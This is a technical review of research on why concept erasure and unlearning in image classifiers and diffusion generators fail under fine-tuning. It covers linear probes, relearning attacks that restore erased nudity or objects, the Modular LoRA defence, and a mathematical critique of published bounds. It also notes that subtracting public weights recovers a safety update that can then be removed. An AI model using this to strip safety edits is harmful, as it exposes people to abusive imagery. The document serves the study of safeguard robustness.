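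Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked for the surviving information inside the network. A classifier's many early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer turns those features into a label. The group had classifiers unlearn whole classes, then froze the features and trained a new last layer on all the classes, including the forgotten one. This test, called a linear probe, measures how easily the features still separate the forgotten class from the rest.

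SalUn had cut accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero. The probe raised it to 92.6%, compared with 94.0% for the original classifier. The features of that class still formed a tight cluster, but unlearning had turned the last layer's weights for the class away from the cluster. When Gao and colleagues restricted SalUn to the last layer, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly better than when SalUn was applied to the whole network. A method can therefore pass the usual tests of unlearning without changing the features.

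The group's control experiment, which ran the same probe on classifiers retrained from scratch without the forgotten classes, weakens the argument considerably. The table gives the probe's accuracy on those classes. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are datasets with more classes. SCRUB trains a classifier so that its outputs on the forgotten data differ from the original classifier's, and NegGrad+ raises the classifier's loss on that data.

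| Classifier | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

A classifier that had never seen the CIFAR-100 class reached 85% on it, more than the original did. Features learned from other classes are often good enough to pick out a new one once someone supplies labels. High probe accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that anything survived, and only the excess over the retrained classifier counts. That excess is 24 to 27 points for the three methods on the 20 Tiny ImageNet classes. On the single CIFAR-10 class, it is 15 points for SalUn and negative for SCRUB and NegGrad+. The same caution applies to *Can Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and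 colleagues, 2026), which also recovered forgotten labels with a linear probe and found the geometry of the features largely unchanged.

Something similar probably holds for image generators. A model that can draw thousands of faces already has most of what it needs to draw one more, and no developer would want to erase that general ability. To erase one person, a developer has to remove the particular combination of features that belongs to her, along with its connection to her name.

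#### Evidence from generators

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky et al., 2025) tested erased generators without training them further. For each picture of an erased concept, it worked backwards to find starting noise from which the erased model would produce that picture. It found many such starting points per picture, and their likelihoods overlapped with those of starting points for unrelated pictures. So the erased models could still draw the concept from fairly ordinary noise. This doesn't show that the ability was left over from the original training, however, because working backwards can also reproduce pictures unlike anything in a model's training data.

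Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used further training aimed at the erased concept, which makes it an attack and not benign fine-tuning. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including a church, a parachute and a French horn. They then tried to restore each object with about 200 steps of a sign-reversed version of ESD and, separately, with 500 steps of DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a generator a new subject from example pictures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten.

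| Erasure method | Original | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timing test on one object, both attacks took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

Fast recovery suggests that the model had little to relearn, but these results are weaker evidence than they look because the training itself may have supplied the concept. DreamBooth shows the model pictures of the erased object, and people use it because it can quickly teach a model something it has never seen. A control would be to run the same 500 steps on an object that was never in the training data. Reversed ESD takes its training target from a model's own predictions for the concept. If those predictions come from the erased model, some trace of the concept must have survived erasure, but if they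 come from the original model, the training copies the concept back. It is unclear which model Liu and Zhang used, because their formula uses the symbol for the weights before erasure, while their discussion refers to signals inside the erased model.

Even when a model keeps its knowledge of an erased concept, that alone doesn't determine how easily the concept returns. Aladawi and colleagues argue that ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, breaks the link between words and pictures but leaves the visual knowledge in the rest of the network. Yet in their tests ESD-x prevented resurgence better than ESD-u, which changes the rest of the network directly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if intact visual knowledge made a concept easy to restore. The golf ball returned after fine-tuning on four concepts with ESD-x, compared with one with ESD-u, and Van Gogh's style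 returned only with ESD-u.

### Distance from the original weights

*From Dormant to Deleted* also tested the claim about distance. For each method, it measured the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. The methods whose forgotten pictures returned most completely, including SCRUB and random relabelling, had moved the weights least. Methods that penalise large weights had moved the weights further and better resisted the pictures' return.

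They then mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. With SCRUB, the mixtures worked about as well as the two original models, which suggests that both models lie in the same broad region of low loss. With the retrained classifier, accuracy collapsed at intermediate mixtures. Distance was a better guide than this mixing test to which methods would hold up under fine-tuning.

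A correlation across a dozen methods could easily have another cause, so the researchers also changed the distance deliberately. One method rewards the model for moving away from its original weights while it trains on the retained pictures. Another adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retained pictures to repair the damage. These two produced the largest distances and the strongest resistance. A third method creates a barrier of high loss between the old and new weights but leaves them fairly close, and it produced less resistance. These results are the strongest evidence that moving the weights matters, at least for classifiers.

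But distance from the original weights can't protect a model by itself. Shuffling a network's hidden units, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way, yet the network computes exactly the same outputs, and further training would restore a forgotten set just as quickly. Adding noise and retraining also destroys part of the old solution and forces the model to learn a replacement, which approximates retraining from scratch with less compute. Distance is probably a by-product of that process, though a useful one because it is easy to measure.

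In the same paper, training restored the classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten pictures, but rounding the weights to fewer digits did not. Accuracy on those pictures stayed low until the rounding was coarse enough to break the classifier altogether. This counts against the simplest form of the small-change view. If unlearning only nudged the weights, rounding should often return them to their old values, and other researchers had recovered unlearned knowledge from language models this way.

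Larger changes also make models perform worse. The classifiers that best resisted relearning were the least accurate on new test images. For generators, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) that robust erasure must damage other concepts in proportion to their overlap with the target, as a donkey overlaps with a horse. None of the thirteen methods they tested both erased strongly and preserved such neighbours well. STEREO almost eliminated leaks through indirect prompts but cut the generation of neighbouring concepts by more than 75%. They studied indirect prompts, not fine-tuning, but their result helps explain why designers of erasure methods keep their edits small.

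### Why harmless pictures would bring it back

The greatest weakness of this explanation is that it doesn't account for the concept returning after training on unrelated data. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post on language models, makes the usual argument that the "path of least resistance for the optimizer" is to reconnect the suppressed behaviour to machinery that is still intact. This argument works if the training rewards the suppressed behaviour. But when a model with Andrew Garfield erased is fine-tuned on portraits of Jimmy Carter, being able to draw Garfield does not lower the loss, so the training does not favour restoring that ability.

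Random steps during fine-tuning would move the weights further from their original values. Stable Diffusion 1.4's image network has about 860 million weights, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random step is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance, including the direction back to the original weights. If fine-tuning shifts the weights "towards their initial state", as Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest, something must push them in that direction.

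One way to fill the gap is to assume that erasure also made the model slightly worse at the fine-tuning pictures. Suppose the original weights sat at the bottom of a valley in the loss on those pictures, and erasure moved them by $\Delta$. Near the bottom, the loss is higher by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^T H\Delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the valley curves in each direction. A small training step then changes the weights by $-\alpha H\Delta$. To see how far this points back towards the original weights, take its product with $-\Delta$:

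$$(-\alpha H\Delta)\cdot(-\Delta) = \alpha\,\Delta^T H\Delta$$

This is positive whenever erasure raised the loss on the fine-tuning pictures. Training on harmless pictures therefore pulls the weights back toward their values before erasure, to the extent that erasure had made the model worse at drawing those pictures.

Several findings fit this explanation. ESD damages faces in general, so fine-tuning on portraits of other celebrities has damage to repair. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that erased celebrities returned much less after fine-tuning on objects, which celebrity erasure had presumably harmed less. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retained pictures with ones the classifier had never trained on. This fits because the original weights are less likely to minimize the loss on new pictures.

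By the same argument, a larger edit may not always be safer. A large edit that damages neighbouring concepts leaves more for later training to repair, and the repair may bring back the target as well. The direction in which fine-tuning pushes the weights would then matter more than how far erasure moved them. Researchers can measure that direction by comparing the fine-tuning update with the change that erasure made.

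## Second explanation: fine-tuning reverses the safety update

In late 2024, Kim, Choi and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, argued in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction to the erasure, so a model first loses the change that made it safe and only then learns the new pictures. All four researchers had worked on SDD. They blame the erasure itself for the concept's return, writing that "the safety training component itself drives the relearning of harmful content".

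The change in question is the *safety update*, the difference between the erased model's weights and the original's. Kim and colleagues isolated it by running ESD and SDD as LoRA training on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that the whole erasure sits in an added matrix, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, beside the original weights $W_0$. Fine-tuning then trains a second LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$, on top of it:

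$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}$$

An experimenter can remove any of these parts, or subtract one instead of adding it, and see what the model then draws.

### Nudity first, cartoons later

Kim and colleagues erased nudity with ESD and then fine-tuned the model on captioned drawings of Pokémon, which contain no people. During training, they tracked the share of images that NudeNet classified as unsafe and how closely the images resembled the training pictures. The unsafe share rose steeply near the start, while the images took on the cartoon style later and gradually. The order was the same with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

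Kim and colleagues concluded that the model undoes its safety training before it learns the new style. If the model had been learning nudity from the new pictures, the two curves should have risen together.

Gradient descent could produce this order. Near a minimum of the loss, each training step multiplies the error along a given direction by $1-\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. With $\alpha h = 0.01$, 200 steps remove 87% of the error, and with $\alpha h = 0.001$ they remove 18%. So if erasure moved the weights in a direction of high curvature, and learning the cartoon style meant moving them in a direction of low curvature, fine-tuning would reverse the erasure before it learned the style. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the curvature, so this is a guess.

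Their comparison has two weaknesses. It used a single, mildly suggestive prompt, which they picked because it gives photorealistic images at first and cartoons after fine-tuning. Its two measures also respond differently to gradual changes in the model. An image counts as unsafe once the classifier's confidence passes 0.7, so a gradual change can show up as a sudden jump, whereas the measure of resemblance has no threshold.

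For the LoRA run, Kim and colleagues generated the images with only the fine-tuning LoRA attached, to see what it had learned. Because the safety LoRA was absent, the rise means that a LoRA trained on Pokémon was making the original model draw more nudity, not that an erased concept had returned. The full fine-tuning run does show an erasure failing, since its images came from the whole fine-tuned model, including the erasure.

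### What the fine-tuning LoRA learned

Researchers can often reverse what a LoRA does by subtracting it. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the safety LoRA from the original model, a prompt that didn't ask for nudity produced explicit images, so this LoRA had mainly learned to suppress nudity. When they instead subtracted the fine-tuning LoRA from the original model, the model drew somewhat less nudity even when the prompt asked for it. They inferred that the fine-tuning LoRA had learned the inverse of the safety update.

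This evidence consists of a few sample images, with no percentages. It also lacks a control. Subtracting a Pokémon LoRA changes the model in many ways, and some of them might reduce nudity by accident. Subtracting a second Pokémon LoRA, trained without the safety update attached, would show how much of the reduction comes from the inverse. A more direct test would compare the two matrices themselves, using their cosine similarity:

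$$\cos = \frac{\langle \Delta W_{\text{ft}},\, \Delta W_{\text{safe}}\rangle}{\|\Delta W_{\text{ft}}\|\;\|\Delta W_{\text{safe}}\|}$$

A perfect inverse would score −1, and two unrelated updates would score close to 0. Kim and colleagues report no such figure.

Their DreamBooth test is better controlled. They trained two LoRAs on the same five photographs of sneakers, one with the safety update attached during training and one without it. They then added each LoRA to the original model and used a prompt that explicitly requested nudity. The LoRA trained with the safety update produced 62% harmful images, and the other produced 32%. Since the photographs and underlying model were the same, the difference must come from either the safety update or chance. The test covered only one prompt and one subject.

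A short calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the best weights for drawing the new pictures are $W_0 + D$. A LoRA trained on the original model would then learn $D$. A LoRA trained with the safety update attached has to supply $D$ and also cancel whatever part of the safety update makes the new pictures harder to draw. If that part is a fraction $k$ of the update, the LoRA learns

$$\Delta W_{\text{ft}} = D - k\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

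Adding this LoRA to the original model gives $W_0 + D - k\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$. This model should draw more nudity than $W_0 + D$, as it did in the sneaker test. Subtracting the LoRA gives $W_0 - D + k\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, which contains some of the safety update and should draw less nudity than the original model. Fine-tuning probably reverses some parts of the safety update more than others, so using a single $k$ is a simplification.

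Kim and colleagues also took the 62% as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies the harmful concept as well as restoring it. But the sneaker test left out the safety update, which stays in the model when someone fine-tunes an erased model in the usual way. The figure is more relevant when people share LoRAs as separate files. Someone could train a sneaker LoRA on an erased model and post it online, and anyone who added it to the original Stable Diffusion could get more nudity than that model generates by itself.

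### Modular LoRA

If the fine-tuning LoRA learns to cancel the safety update because the update is there during training, the remedy is to take it away. Kim and colleagues call their version *Modular LoRA*. It has three steps:

1. Detach the safety LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W_0$.
2. Train the fine-tuning LoRA on those weights. The result is $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$.
3. Reattach the safety LoRA before generating images.

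The final model is

$$W^{\star} = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}^{\star}$$

This model has the same form as the ordinary fine-tuned model, except that its fine-tuning LoRA was trained without the safety update, so the LoRA learns only $D$ in the calculation above.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three sets of pictures: Pokémon, the cartoon series *Naruto*, and Danbooru, a site that collects Japanese-style illustrations. They excluded nudity from all three, although some of the Danbooru pictures are suggestive. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet flagged for nudity and the share that Q16 flagged for other harmful content, averaged over the three sets.

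| Erasure | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with safety LoRA attached | Modular LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD, nudity | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| ESD, other harmful content | 41.4% | 66.6% | 48.7% |

They also fine-tuned the original model, with nothing erased, on the same pictures. Its nudity score fell from 56.5% to 50.8%, while the erased models' scores rose, which rules out the idea that the models learned nudity from the cartoons. The drop in the original model may also explain why SDD's score ended up lower with Modular LoRA than before any fine-tuning.

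Modular LoRA doesn't fully prevent erased concepts from returning. For other harmful content, the score rose by 7 points, compared with 25 under ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Danbooru, the ESD model's nudity score on one set of explicit prompts rose from 8% to 19%, compared with 50% without the method. The fine-tuning LoRA in these tests had no safety update to reverse, so the remaining rise must have another cause. The two LoRAs, which were trained separately, may interfere with each other when combined. Kim and colleagues warn that both detectors are often wrong, with NudeNet sometimes mistaking balls or fruit for breasts, so the increase from 4.5% to 6.1% may not be real.

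Modular LoRA also kept Van Gogh's style from returning. After erasure with ESD, the average CLIP score on titles of his paintings was 0.171, compared with 0.313 for the original model. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 0.199, while Modular LoRA left it at 0.165. The 0.199 score probably understates the return, because the paintings came back in a simplified cartoon form that CLIP matches less well to the titles.

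Detaching the safety LoRA didn't stop the models from learning new material. In a separate DreamBooth test, images from Modular LoRA matched the new subjects about as well as those from full fine-tuning.

### Signatures in FLUX.1

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev], a larger and newer generator from Black Forest Labs. When they prompted it for a portrait signed by the artist, 3% of the images had a signature before fine-tuning, and 25% did after 2,000 steps of LoRA training on Pokémon pictures, which have no signatures. In a similar run of 1,500 steps, prompts for nudity produced more explicit images than before. The group concluded that fine-tuning reactivates concepts that safety training had suppressed.

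That conclusion assumes that FLUX.1 had safety training that suppressed signatures. Kim and colleagues acknowledged in November 2024 that its maker had not disclosed how much safety training the model had received. So nobody outside the company could say what the safety update was, or whether one existed.

The signatures may also have a simpler explanation. Artists sign drawings far more often than photographers sign portraits, so a model that has shifted towards drawing may add signatures for that reason alone, especially when the prompt requests one. Asking the original FLUX.1 for a signed *cartoon* portrait would test this. Until someone runs that test, the signatures are weak evidence that fine-tuning reversed a safety update.

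Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, provide better evidence about newer models because they did the erasing themselves. They applied ESD to Stable Diffusion 3 and then fine-tuned it on harmless images with non-English captions. The model's robustness score was 0.30. By the paper's formula, 0.5 means no change and lower scores mean more harmful output. Fine-tuning with English captions gave a score of 0.56, which indicates no damage by the same formula.

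### Is this different from drifting back?

According to the first explanation, fine-tuning returns the weights towards their original values. The second describes nearly the same movement. Moving in a straight line from $W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ towards $W_0$ means adding $-k\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, with $k$ growing from 0 to 1, and a LoRA that has learned the inverse of the safety update adds this same term. Kim and colleagues themselves suggest that the weights "initially shift back toward states close to the original pre-trained configuration".

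If fine-tuning overshot, with $k$ greater than 1, the model would be less safe than if nobody had erased anything. A reversal could explain that, but a drift back couldn't. The published scores show no sign of overshooting. For ESD and SDD, with full and LoRA fine-tuning, on all three sets of pictures and all five sets of test prompts, the erased model always produced less nudity than the original model fine-tuned on the same pictures. If the fine-tuned original's 50.8% is the ceiling, LoRA fine-tuning restored only about 27% of the lost nudity after ESD and 54% after SDD.

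Kim and colleagues add evidence about the cause of the movement. Modular LoRA also moves the weights away from the erased model's, by adding a LoRA trained on the same pictures, but most of the erasure survives. Unless that LoRA happens to be much smaller than the ordinary one, the direction of the change must matter, and training with the safety update attached produces the harmful direction. This counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which erasure is a delicate adjustment that almost any further training will upset. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) speculate along similar lines in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* that erasure makes a model safe only at its exact weights and leaves the weights around it unsafe, so harmless training can push the model into an unsafe region.

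This fits the repair argument from the first explanation, in which fine-tuning pulls the weights back to the extent that erasure had made the model worse at the new pictures. Detaching the safety update removes that damage, so fine-tuning no longer has a reason to pull the weights back. The success of Modular LoRA therefore supports the second explanation without counting against the first. The second explanation also depends on part of the first, because undoing the safety update can restore a concept only if the rest of the model still contains it. That was guaranteed in these experiments, because the original weights were kept frozen under the safety LoRA.

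The explanations seem to disagree about large safety updates. Under the first explanation, moving the weights further should make an erasure more durable. Under the second, a larger update could give fine-tuning more to undo, and Kim and colleagues suggest that SDD lost more of its safety than ESD because it removes nudity more aggressively. But they trained SDD's safety LoRA at a tenth of ESD's learning rate for the same 1,500 steps, so it probably moved the weights less. SDD's larger loss may therefore support the first explanation. Measuring the size of both updates would settle which explanation it supports.

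UCE is a harder case for the second explanation. If fine-tuning reversed every safety update, it should reverse UCE's too, yet Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the celebrities UCE erased hardly returned. Perhaps UCE leaves little damage to repair because its formula explicitly protects the concepts to be preserved. In that case, the resurgence seen with other methods would be caused by the damage that accompanies erasure rather than by the erasure itself.

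The reversal could also be described as ordinary catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new. An erased model most recently learned to suppress nudity, and nothing in a set of Pokémon pictures reinforces that. Kim and colleagues argue that the effect goes beyond forgetting because the model relearns exactly the behaviour that erasure had suppressed. But a model that forgot the suppression would do the same. One could test whether safety updates are special by attaching a LoRA that suppresses something innocuous, such as the colour green in pictures of cars, and seeing whether Pokémon training reverses that too.

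Evidence from inside the network is still indirect. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each compare queries and keys separately. They fine-tuned models erased with several methods and compared each head's output with that of the same head in the original Stable Diffusion. A group of 30 heads ended up closer to the original than the others did, which Li and colleagues describe as realignment. However, they had chosen those 30 because fine-tuning the original model changes them least, so the erasure may never have moved them far. Measuring the same distances in the erased models before fine-tuning would show whether the heads had moved back toward the original.

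### Who can detach the safety update

Modular LoRA requires the person doing the fine-tuning to know that the model has a safety update, to have it as a separate file, and to want it back afterwards. The developer may have merged the safety LoRA into the weights, which leaves no separate file. *TRACE* (2025), which also uses LoRAs for erasure, presents merging as a way to produce a standalone model. If the original weights are public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a user can recover the update by subtraction:

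$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = W_{\text{erased}} - W_0$$

This would work for a closed-form edit or full fine-tuning as well as for a LoRA, although Kim and colleagues tested only LoRAs.

Anyone who can detach the safety update can leave it off and use the unsafe model. A detachable safety LoRA is therefore as easy to delete as an output filter, and changing the weights was meant to avoid that weakness. Modular LoRA's second step trains on the original weights, so a developer who wants to keep those weights secret can't offer the method to the public.

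The method suits a company that keeps its weights private and fine-tunes models on its customers' pictures. The company can detach the safety update, train the model, and reattach the update without the customer handling the unsafe model. Kim and colleagues have this case in mind, and say they can't restrict what people do with openly released weights. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues propose "temporary jailbreaking" for companies that fine-tune language models, which seems to be a related idea.

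Even such a company would have to detach the update again for each new round of training. This step is needed. Kim and colleagues report that after they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on photographs of a particular person's face, it could generate nude images of that person. They withheld those results on ethical grounds.

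## Third explanation: fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased concept

Repairing damage might explain why harmless training pulls the weights back, but not why it would bring back one particular face. Suriyakumar and colleagues added a geometric explanation in the 2025 revision of their paper, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. Drawing Jimmy Carter and Andrew Garfield presumably depends on many of the same weights, such as those for eyes, jaws and skin. If so, gradients from Carter's portraits point partly in directions that affect how the model draws Garfield, and training on Carter also moves the model along those directions.

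The group proved two bounds for a very simple diffusion model. They concluded that in this model any overlap between the gradients and the erased concept is enough to cause some resurgence, but the bounds don't support that. A weaker version is true, and researchers could test it in a real generator.

### A diffusion model with one matrix

The simple model has no layers and no prompts. A picture is a list of $d$ numbers, $x_0$, which varies around zero with covariance $\Sigma$. Adding noise $\epsilon$ gives

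$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $\alpha$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean picture). The model predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix $W$, and training minimises the average of $\|Wx_t-\epsilon\|^2$. The argument needs three more definitions:

- The erased subspace $\mathcal{C}$ contains the directions in picture space that make up the concept. The projection $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{C}$ and drops the rest. Erasure counts as successful when $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$.
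- The gradient subspace $\mathcal{S}$ contains every direction that the gradients from individual fine-tuning examples span between them.
- The leakage $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the two. It is the smallest eigenvalue of $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$ and lies between 0 and 1.

The *gradient bound* describes how hard fine-tuning pushes an erased model in the concept's directions:

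$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla\mathcal{L}\| \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The push has a guaranteed minimum size, which grows with the overlap and the amount of noise.

The *sensitivity bound* describes how far the weights then move:

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\Delta W\| \ge \frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)}$$

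Here $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along any direction in $\mathcal{C}$. The less the pictures vary in the concept's directions, the larger the guaranteed change. Suriyakumar and colleagues call this amplification. Even a small gradient can produce a large update where the loss curves gently.

In the proof of the gradient bound, the gradient is written as $2A$, where $A$ is the average product of the model's error and its input. A lemma relates the part of $A$ in $\mathcal{C}$ to the part in $\mathcal{S}$, with an added factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$. A separate calculation shows that, after successful erasure, error and input have a correlation of size $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ along any direction in $\mathcal{C}$. The sensitivity bound relies on the loss being quadratic in $W$. Along the gradient, the loss is then a parabola, and the distance to its minimum is the size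 of the gradient divided by the curvature.

The group considers some accidental overlap realistic in high-dimensional spaces. If any overlap is enough to revive the concept, some resurgence would be practically inevitable, whatever images the user chose for fine-tuning.

### The same gradient for any pictures

The gradient in this model is easy to compute exactly, without a bound. The noisy picture has covariance $\alpha\Sigma+(1-\alpha)I$, and its average product with the noise is $\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,I$, so

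$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = 2W\big(\alpha\Sigma + (1-\alpha)I\big) - 2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,I$$

Projecting onto $\mathcal{C}$ and setting $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$ removes the entire first term:

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla\mathcal{L} = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

The initial gradient in the erased subspace does not depend on $\Sigma$, the covariance of the pictures, so portraits of other celebrities, lobsters and blank grey rectangles all produce the same one. Its size is $2\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ times the square root of the number of dimensions in $\mathcal{C}$. The gradient bound is therefore true, because $\gamma$ never exceeds 1, but the overlap does not affect the gradient.

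The push comes from the noise, because the model is trained to predict noise in every direction, including those in $\mathcal{C}$, and a model with $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$ predicts none there. Any fine-tuning will start to correct this. Whether the concept returns depends on where the correction ends, which neither bound addresses.

### One direction and two datasets

Suppose the concept occupies a single direction, so that $W$ has just one relevant number, the weight $w$, and set $\alpha=0.5$. If the fine-tuning pictures have variance $s$ in this direction, the loss is lowest at

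$$w = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha s + 1-\alpha} = \frac{0.71}{0.5s + 0.5}$$

To see what the model would draw, subtract the predicted noise from the noisy picture and rescale. This gives the model's estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,w\,x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

The table compares pictures that lack the concept (variance 0) with pictures rich in it (variance 4). Both runs start from the erased model, with $w=0$.

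| Fine-tuning pictures | Initial gradient | Final weight | Clean picture in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | $1.41\,x_t$ |
| Without the concept | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Rich in the concept | −1.41 | 0.28 | $1.13\,x_t$ |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.14 for both sets of pictures. The second moves it to 0.27 for the pictures without the concept and to 0.21 for those with it.

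Fine-tuning on pictures without the concept moves the weight to 1.41, five times as far as fine-tuning on pictures rich in it, which moves it to 0.28. At 1.41, the model's estimate of the clean picture contains nothing in that direction, so the model will never draw the concept. At 0.28, the estimate keeps most of what was in the noisy picture. A large weight change inside $\mathcal{C}$ can therefore mean that the concept is completely absent, and this is also when the "amplification" in the sensitivity bound is strongest.

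The first problem is the definition of successful erasure, $P_{\mathcal{C}}W=0$. In a model that predicts noise, a weight of zero makes the model treat all the noise in that direction as part of the picture, so it removes nothing. A model trained from scratch on pictures without the concept would fail this test, because its weight would reach 1.41.

### Problems with the bounds themselves

Even as a measure of overlap, $\gamma$ is usually zero. It is a smallest eigenvalue, so it is zero whenever any direction in $\mathcal{S}$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal{C}$. For example, if the concept is one direction and the fine-tuning gradients span that direction and one other, the gradients cover the concept completely, but $\gamma=0$ and both bounds guarantee only that a size is at least zero. This is the normal situation, because fine-tuning images nearly always teach a model something besides the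 erased concept.

Read literally, the definition is stricter still. Each gradient in the linear model contains random noise in every direction, so enough examples make $\mathcal{S}$ the whole space. Then $\gamma$ is zero unless the erased concept also fills the whole space. So *some* overlap, which is what the group assumes, isn't enough to make $\gamma$ positive.

One could partly fix $\gamma$ by taking the smallest eigenvalue only over directions within $\mathcal{S}$, but then the lemma behind the gradient bound fails. Its proof splits a matrix into a part in $\mathcal{S}$ and a part outside it, projects both onto $\mathcal{C}$, and adds the sizes of the results, ignoring that the two projections can cancel. For example, in two dimensions, let $\mathcal{C}$ be the horizontal axis, $\mathcal{S}$ the diagonal, and the matrix a single vertical column of length 1. The matrix's projection onto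 $\mathcal{C}$ is zero, but the lemma requires its squared size to be at least one quarter.

The sensitivity bound also contains an arithmetic slip. The lemma that should support it divides the gradient by $2(\alpha\lambda+1-\alpha)$. Inserting the gradient bound cancels the 2 in the numerator, which leaves

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)}$$

This is half the printed figure. In the one-direction example, where $\gamma=1$, the corrected formula gives 1.41 for pictures without the concept and 0.28 for pictures rich in it. These are exactly the distances from zero to the two best weights. The printed formula requires moves of at least 2.83 and 0.57, which would overshoot those weights.

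The lemma's claim about "any update" is also false, since an update of zero is a counterexample. The proof covers only one step along the gradient, of the length that lowers the loss most, whereas ordinary fine-tuning takes many small steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first step in the example moves the weight by 0.014, a hundredth of the change the corrected bound requires when the pictures lack the concept.

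All of these mistakes can be fixed except the definition of erasure. Even with the factor of two corrected or a better overlap measure, the theorem would still be about weight changes, and the example shows that such changes may or may not bring the concept back.

### A version that works

The natural fix is to call a concept erased when the model's estimate of the clean picture contains nothing in $\mathcal{C}$. That requires $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = P_{\mathcal{C}}/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, which is the weight of 1.41 in the example. The gradient in the erased subspace becomes

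$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{2\alpha}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}\Sigma$$

Fine-tuning now brings back some of the concept if the pictures vary in the concept's directions. If they don't vary there at all, $P_{\mathcal{C}}\Sigma$ is zero and the erasure stays intact. In the one-direction case, a variance of 4 lowers the weight from 1.41 to 0.28. A variance of 0.1 lowers it only to 1.29, at which the clean picture contains $0.13\,x_t$. A small overlap therefore brings back only a little of the concept, which is roughly what Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted to show.

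In this version, the concept returns faster and further in directions where the fine-tuning pictures vary a lot, which reverses the claim about low-variance directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers half of the remaining distance when the variance is 4 and only 11% when it is 0.1.

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, reached a similar conclusion for knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and other entities as lists of numbers and use them to rank possible facts. Using a linear analysis, they calculated how much of an edit survives later training on other facts. The fraction that survives in a given direction is $\sigma/(\lambda+\sigma)$, where $\lambda$ is how strongly that direction affects the other facts' scores and $\sigma$ is smaller for longer training. If $\lambda$ is four times $\sigma$, a fifth of the edit in that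 direction survives. Nearly all of the edit survives in directions that hardly affect those scores.

In their analysis, the change in a forgotten fact's score is, to first order, the product of a *residual* and an *alignment*. The residual is how much worse the edit made the model at the new facts. The alignment is how strongly correcting those facts affects the forgotten one. If either is zero, the forgotten fact does not come back. This connects overlap to the repair argument, because the damage from the edit determines how much there is to correct, and overlap determines how much of that correction reaches the erased concept. In the experiments, forgetting a fact disturbed other facts about the same people or places, and later training on those facts moved the shared parameters back.

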